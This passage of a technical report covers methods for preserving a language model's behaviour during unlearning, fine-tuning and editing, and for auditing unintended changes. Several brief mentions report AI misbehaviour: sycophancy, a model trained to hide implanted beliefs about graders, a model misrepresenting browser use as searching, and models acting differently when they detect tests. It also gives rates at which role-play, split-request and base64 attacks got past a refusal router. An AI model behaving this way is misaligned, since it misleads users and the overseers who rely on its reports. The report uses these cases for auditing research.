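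Their own remedy, CPO, stores no old examples. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and restrains them during later training. This raised the outside average to 64.3, above the original model's score, but accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, fell from 68.2 to 49.4. No weights are marked during the first task, so CPO doesn't protect the original model's abilities at that stage. The developer also has to choose what share of the weights to mark and how strongly to restrain them.

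On-policy training also reinforces harmful changes along with useful ones if the reward favors both. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension during reinforcement learning, and the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, partly because of a reward based on users' ratings. Fact edits can be difficult to make this way because, if the original model almost never gives the new answer, it will rarely produce that answer for training to reward.

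### Unlearning from the forget set alone

SHRED applies a similar idea to unlearning, using only the forget set. It assumes that the words carrying the unwanted information are those the model gives the lowest probabilities. In a sentence about an author's birth, for example, the name and date usually get lower probabilities than "was born on".

The method runs the original model on each passage to forget and ranks the tokens by probability, skipping the opening tokens because they have too little context. By default, it marks the least probable half for forgetting. At each marked position, it removes the memorized token from the original model's predictions and rescales the rest. If the original model gives "June" a probability of 0.8 and "March" and "August" 0.1 each, the new target gives "March" and "August" 0.5 each. At unmarked positions, the target is the original prediction. The method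 then trains the model to match these targets. A second version also removes the other most likely tokens at each marked position, so that the model forgets paraphrases too.

Half of each forget passage therefore serves as the preservation set. The table shows results from four of the tests. Scores on removed material should fall, and other scores should stay the same.

| Material to forget | Removed material, before and after | Retained behavior tested | Before and after |
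|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles | 0.584 → 0.202 | Held-out questions on retained news | 0.552 → 0.389 |
| Harry Potter books | 0.594 → 0.237 | Held-out questions on retained text | 0.669 → 0.519 |
| Real people (RWKU) | 80.1 → 27.7 | Knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency | 63.5 → 56.5 |
| Facts about entities (Hubble) | 1.000 → 0.113 | MMLU | 0.501 → 0.512 |

SHRED removed most of the targeted material in all four, but it lost more than a fifth of the retained score on the first two. MMLU didn't fall, though that test often misses damage near the target. Hu and colleagues report a better overall tradeoff for SHRED than for methods that use a retain set. But in their main RWKU results, one such method removed slightly more (26.5) and kept more general ability (58.2).

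An average again hid some of the damage on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The probability of correct answers about authors the model should remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but the combined utility score rose from 0.63 to 0.66 because the model improved on questions about real authors and world facts. Its earlier training on the invented authors had made it worse at those questions.

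The share of tokens to forget is the main choice in SHRED. Marking 10 percent preserved most abilities but removed little, while marking every token removed the most and did the most damage. Shares of 50 to 75 percent gave the best tradeoff on TOFU. The RWKU tests cover much more than the subject of the forget set, and their combined score fell by 7 points. A biography contains little that would preserve a model's programming ability or conversational tone, and the experiments didn't measure either.

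### Averaging the old and new weights

Another approach lets training change the model freely, then moves the weights part of the way back. If θ₀ is the original model and θ is the trained one, the averaged model is

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

with α between 0 and 1. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B after training it to be helpful and harmless. They measured losses in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and translation from French. For a given gain in alignment, averaging preserved more of these abilities than nearly all of its competitors, which included early stopping and penalties on weight change. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when replay used four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. That text was still only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

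For small weight changes, setting α to 0.2 leaves about a fifth of every change in loss, wanted or unwanted, so averaging does no better than a weaker intervention. But KL divergence from the original model grows with the square of the weight change, so the same α leaves only about 4 percent of it. Averaging should therefore help if the intended improvement comes early along the path between the two models and most of the damage comes later. Another explanation, from Lin and colleagues, is that the two models rely on partly different features, so a model that combines them is less likely to fail.

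They recommend an α of 0.2 and also developed a version with separate values for the lower, middle and upper layers. With an average α of 0.2, this version raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, from 37.5 to 38.9. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a set of user requests rose from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. These are small gains on models from 2023 and 2024, so developers should recheck the recommended value on current ones.

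The mixing weight α applies equally to every behavior, so it can't protect an unusually fragile one without also weakening the intervention. Developers also choose α from test scores, so those tests serve as the preservation set. Lin and colleagues modeled their tests on InstructGPT's, which had already revealed losses, and did not test manner, calibration or over-refusal. A small α also may not suit fact edits, because moving a fifth of the way toward a new answer may not make it the model's first choice.

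### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also avoid damaging the weights by not changing them. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) puts a filter in front of the model. The filter stores an embedding of each request to forget something and compares every new prompt with the stored embeddings. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the user gets a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise, the original model answers.

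Every prompt below the threshold gets exactly the response the original model would have given, even if nobody listed that behavior. No other method in this report guarantees this. The only damage comes from prompts the router refuses by mistake.

Across four benchmarks, the router's precision averaged 0.90 and its recall averaged 0.93, so about one in ten of its refusals blocked a legitimate question, and about 7 percent of questions about removed material got through. Mistakes could make up a much larger share of refusals in ordinary use, where few prompts concern removed material. If one prompt in 10,000 did, and the router wrongly refused one in 1,000 of the others, about ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes.

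As with unlearning, damage was greatest near the target. In one benchmark, the router had to block questions that invite false answers, such as one about EU countries with big oil reserves. On similar but harmless questions, such as one about EU countries known for wine, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.59. On general common-sense questions, it fell only from 0.826 to 0.815, though this loss grew slightly at each of the three stages as requests accumulated. Adding a stored request can never lower a prompt's highest similarity to any stored request, so a prompt that the router refuses stays refused. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the thousands or millions of requests a real service might receive.

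The threshold was 0.8 for two benchmarks and 0.9 for the other two. With a lower threshold, the router catches more attempts to get around it but refuses more harmless prompts. At 0.8, it caught 78 percent of attacks that used role-play but only 41 percent of those that split a request into pieces. At 0.7, it caught 96 percent of the role-play attacks and just over 65 percent of the split requests. It did poorly on requests in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The knowledge is still in the model, so anyone who bypasses the router can retrieve it.

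The router also depends on a list of examples. To train its embedding model, Bae and colleagues took 6,000 ordinary questions and generated paraphrases as matches and look-alikes with different answers as non-matches. When they replaced the look-alikes with random questions, precision fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The look-alikes work much like a preservation set, except that they limit what the router refuses instead of holding the model's answers fixed. The harmless prompts used in testing were mostly short factual or common-sense questions, so the results don't show how often the router would interrupt a long conversation or a programming task.

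Other routing methods make different errors. GUARD trains a new classifier for each forget set. In Bae and colleagues' comparison, it caught 94 percent of the relevant questions, but only 35 percent of the questions it flagged were relevant. GUARD limits the harm from false flags by blocking particular words instead of the whole answer, but this takes about 25 seconds per query. O3 adds a small set of trained weights and uses a detector to decide how strongly they apply to each prompt. If the detector applies them even partly to an unrelated prompt, the answer can change. After three rounds of unlearning invented authors, O3's score on world facts had fallen from 0.913 to 0.219.

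A developer can supply new facts without changing the weights by putting the evidence in the prompt. This helped with the reasoning questions in MedKIT that edited models failed. The system must then find the right evidence for each prompt, and that search can make the same two kinds of error as a router. Neither this approach nor a router suits an intervention meant to affect almost every response, such as making a model less sycophantic, because there is no separate group of prompts to route.

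## How should a developer assemble the set and test what it missed?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for building a preservation set, but results from separate studies support an order of work. For example, a developer might have a chat assistant that too readily helps people secretly track other adults. The developer plans to fine-tune it to refuse such requests and can use up to 1,000 reference prompts during training.

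### Write down what must change

The assistant must refuse to explain how to hide spyware on a partner's phone, and it should also refuse when the question comes in French, inside a role-play or as a request for code. It should still help someone find a lost phone or check their own car for a hidden tracker. Other cases are undecided, such as a parent who wants to track a 17-year-old's location. The developer has to settle these cases or keep them out of both the safety examples and the preservation set, since adding one to the preservation set would lock in the old answer.

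A target is too narrow if it is described only by its most obvious wording. Peleg and colleagues tested for this problem with indirect questions, which never name the topic. After they used RMU with their narrower training set to make a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, direct questions recovered 4 percent of the facts, but direct and indirect questions together recovered 80 percent. In the tracking case, an indirect request might ask how to know when a girlfriend gets home without asking her.

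The choice of target examples also affects how much damage there is to prevent. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* studies requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or book when nobody knows which training passages are responsible. Choosing passages by shared words or exact matches often suppressed the text only weakly. A method that took the evaluation into account suppressed it almost completely, but also damaged content that nobody had asked to remove.

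### Build the candidate pool

Usage records show what people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew random user turns from ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after each one and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They wanted to predict misbehavior before a release, but the shortened conversations could also be candidates for a preservation set.

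Records contain few examples of rare behaviors, so the developer adds prompts for every category in a capability taxonomy such as CapTrack, including tool use, citation and long documents. A language model can write these prompts where real examples are scarce. However, written tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the examples from each conventional test and 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so a set made only of written prompts could preserve its behavior on tests but little of its behavior in real use.

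The pool also needs neighbors of the target. Some share its subject, such as questions about finding a lost phone. Others share only its form, such as "How do I put a birthday playlist on my wife's phone without her noticing?", or only a word, such as a question about tracking a parcel. Peleg and colleagues had one language model reword the training questions about the facts to be forgotten and a different one reword the test questions about them, so that a model couldn't do well just by adapting to one style of wording. A developer can do the same with generated neighbors.

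### Set aside whole categories

Before training, the developer removes two kinds of audit material from the pool. One is a random sample of real conversations, for estimating how often damage occurs in ordinary use. The other is whole categories, because a random split would leave the same kinds of behavior in both the pool and the audit material. SUITE did this for subjects in its held-out tiers, and a developer can also do it for languages, formats and styles. In the tracking case, the developer might hold out everything in Portuguese, all poetry and all questions about pet trackers.

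Choosing the held-out categories at random is safer than picking them by hand, since a developer might hold out the ones that seem least likely to break. High-stakes behaviors should stay in the preservation set. All prompts from one user or one template should go together into either the preservation set or the audit, or near copies of the reference prompts will end up in the audit.

A few held-out categories can show that protection fails to spread, but they are weak evidence that it does. If the developer picks ten categories at random and finds no damage, up to a quarter of the listed categories could still be damaged, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate also doesn't cover categories that nobody thought to list.

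Holding out a category leaves it unprotected. After the audit, the developer can move it into the preservation set and hold out different categories in the next round.

### Run a trial, then choose the 1,000

The developer next fine-tunes a copy of the model with no preservation set and compares it with the original across the pool. Jin and Ren found almost no correlation between damage and a passage's similarity to the new task, so measuring the damage directly justifies the extra training run. Sampled answers vary even when the weights don't change, so the developer should also compare the original model with itself and count only differences larger than the ones that comparison shows.

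A ranking by trial damage is a poor guide on its own because training with the set can shift the damage elsewhere. The table shows one way to combine the ranking with other considerations.

| Part of the set | Prompts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors of the target | 350 | Narrow removals tend to do the most damage nearby |
| High-stakes behaviors | 150 | A single failure could be serious |
| Designed sample | 250 | Covers directions that the other prompts miss |
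| Random sample of real use | 250 | Represents ordinary requests without relying on any theory of damage |

This split illustrates the reasoning, but no experiment has shown that it is best. The developer would choose the prompts that changed most in the trial for about half of the neighbor prompts, and choose the rest to cover a range of subjects, forms and shared words. The high-stakes prompts might cover suicidal users, medication doses and people who suspect that a former partner is tracking them. Some should be harmful requests that the original model refuses, since a safety fine-tune on one subject could weaken refusals on another.

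For the designed sample, the developer starts from the 500 prompts already chosen and adds those that most improve a criterion such as the log-determinant. A near-optimal design for 40 features needs about 225 points, so the 250 places in this sample can cover only roughly 40 features. If damage were exactly linear in those features, an unlisted behavior in the pool could move by at most nine times the tolerance.

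The random sample guards against mistakes in the features. It has a 92 percent chance of including a kind of request that makes up 1 percent of use, but only a 22 percent chance of including one that makes up 0.1 percent. If the trial finds damage scattered far from the target, the developer should include fewer neighbors and enlarge the random and designed samples.

The developer then trains the model to keep its outputs on these prompts close to the original's, and checks the worst prompt as well as the average. The developer also needs a separate batch of prompts for choosing settings such as the penalty weight, and doesn't look at the audit material until those choices are final.

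### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a fraction p of the conversations in some population is damaged. The chance that n random draws are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 clean draws, the audit supports an upper limit of 0.99 percent on the damage rate. For n clean draws, the limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

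| Clean random draws | Upper limit on the damage rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Rare behaviors are hard to find by drawing examples at random. By the same calculation, a developer needs about 30,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one example of a behavior that makes up 1 in 10,000 draws. If the intervention damages only half of those examples, the developer needs about 60,000 draws to have the same chance of seeing a damaged one. If the developer can name the rare behavior, such as answering questions about medicine doses for infants, it takes less work to search the records for such questions and draw 300 of them. If the test finds no damage in those 300, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the damage rate is at most about 1 percent for that behavior, but not for others.

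A count of zero doesn't mean that the rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is 0.5 percent, a run of clean draws long enough to support an upper limit of 1 percent occurs 22 percent of the time. Clean results are even weaker evidence that a rare harm has become rarer. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 520 prompts produce no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1 percent as if it is 0.05 percent, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. Reducing that ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 clean prompts.

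The formula also depends on how the developer runs the audit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and requires independent draws and a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who keeps sampling until the result looks good needs a different method. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates, and all the prompts from a template pass or fail together, the audit has only 30 independent draws and the limit is 9.5 percent. A grader that catches only 80 percent of real damage also raises the limit, from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

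Separate claims about many categories need more draws per category, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) raises this problem for safety certification, where engineers monitor many possible failures at once. To state a 1 percent limit for each of 20 categories with 95 percent confidence that all 20 hold, a developer needs about 600 clean draws per category instead of 300.

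The claim covers only the population the developer sampled, however large the sample. An audit of last month's English chats doesn't cover Portuguese, and it covers next month's chats only if use stays similar. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may account for some of that variation.

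### Repair the failures and audit again

Suppose the developer audits 3,000 conversations and finds three in which the assistant has become curt with grieving users. The upper limit on the damage rate is then about 0.26 percent. The developer adds a range of conversations about grief to the preservation set, because training on just the three failed prompts might fix only those answers. The developer can still use the failed prompts to check for the same fault, but they no longer provide evidence about unlisted behaviors.

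The other 2,997 prompts are compromised too, because the developer has used their results to decide what to train on. Suppose every version of a model damages 1 percent of conversations. Any one version has a 5 percent chance of passing an audit of 300 draws. If the developer tries ten versions that fail in unrelated places, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent, so a clean result is weak evidence that the version does no damage. The next audit therefore needs new draws and newly held-out categories. A developer who expects several rounds should seal several audit sets at the start.

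### Search for changes that nobody listed

An audit needs a definition of damage, and a grader that checks for wrong answers and refusals may miss a change in tone. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 compare two versions of a model without a list of behaviors to check.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave the original and edited models the same prompts and had a language model describe how the replies differed. They kept a description only if another language model could use it to tell which of the two had written a reply to a new prompt. They tested this method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after ten fact edits. The edited model often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because of the subjects of the edits, and it was more likely to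 justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no test of personality and values showed almost no change.

The result depended on the prompts. Pope and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions they generated from prompts about personality and values passed. Of 50 descriptions generated from factual-completion prompts, an average of 10 passed, and these showed that the model's replies had become less complete and less accurate. Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical replies and may miss rare failures.

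*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4 percent of comparisons. One also detected that the model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Both found an undocumented increase in tables between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies containing them had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. But neither detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts gave that model a chance to show the assumption, and its replies never stated it.

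Internal measurements can reveal changes that don't appear in the replies. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of a model on the same ordinary text and recorded which next tokens had gained the most, even if the model would rarely choose them. They tested a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked high because the model had learned that graders favor recipes containing it. The choice of text matters for this method too, since Spanish or multilingual text revealed a belief about color words in Spanish answers, and math problems revealed one about probabilities. Someone must also work out from the list of words what the model has learned.

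*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looks at internal activity on the first few tokens of random web text. An AI investigator with these measurements was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models. But mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. A preservation set also adds unrelated material to training, so it could hide the trace too. Diff Mining did better than this activation-based method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

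Crosscoders learn a common dictionary of internal features for two models, and a feature that only one model uses points to a difference between them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this found more of the real differences but usually produced more false alarms. They suggest that model comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but did not test this. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report that existing crosscoders perform poorly when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behavior. Their revised version isolated the relevant features in ten deliberately altered models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

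These searches can also report patterns that don't exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested methods in which a language model looks for patterns in one model's behavior, a closely related task. Between 40 and 95 percent of the reported patterns were false. Using half of the queries to find patterns and half to test them with new prompts brought the rate down to around the 10 percent target, but reduced true discoveries by 36 percent on average. Their own method, DISCO, found more true patterns under the same limit, partly because the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many patterns to test. In a preservation audit, the developer can follow up doubtful leads, since a missed change usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. The developer should report only the patterns that also appear with new prompts.

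Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations can be used for a similar search. Their automated audit, applied afterwards to GPT-5.1, found that the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, a fault nobody had been tracking. But the simulation underestimated how common this would be in a later model, GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real systems, including how the model's tools behaved. An audit should therefore run the model with the same instructions and tools that users will get.

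### Costs and private data

Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per description on automated comparison, or roughly $18 for the 200 descriptions they generated for each intervention. Large audits cost more because both versions of the model have to answer every prompt, and someone has to judge the differences. At two minutes per pair of answers, a person would need 10 hours to judge 300 pairs and 1,000 hours to judge 30,000. Developers can use an automated grader for the large audit and have people check every answer it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

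Privacy rules also limit what the pool can contain. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying information, from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attachments. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in those settings, and failures may matter most in some of them. A model trained on real conversations may also memorize private details. A developer can reduce that risk by rewriting the reference prompts with invented details and keeping the real prompts for the audit.

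Outside researchers can use WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in private data. The WildChat rates typically predicted the private ones to within a factor of about three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, so it is a reasonable source for ordinary chat but a poor one for long tasks.

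### Report the set so that others can see its gaps

A developer who can't publish private prompts can still publish the number of prompts in each category, including categories with none. The table shows an invented report for the tracking case after a second, clean audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended change | Refuse help with tracking other adults in secret |
| Left undecided | Parents who want to track teenagers |
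| Reference prompts | 1,000, with counts by source, language and category |
| Categories with no reference prompts | Poetry, legal citation, documents over 50 pages |
| Population audited | English and Spanish chats from October, without attachments or business accounts |
| Definition of damage | A worse answer or a new refusal, as judged by a named grader that caught 80 percent of known failures |
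| Random audit | 3,000 new draws, no failures, limit of 0.125 percent after allowing for missed failures |
| Held-out categories | Ten drawn by lot, with the result for each |
| Earlier audits | One, with three failures, now used for training |

The developer should commit to a grader, a tolerance and a sample size before opening the audit. Williams and colleagues similarly froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the held-out results, so the 21-fold error counted against their method. The report should give the results for each category and the worst cases as well as the average.
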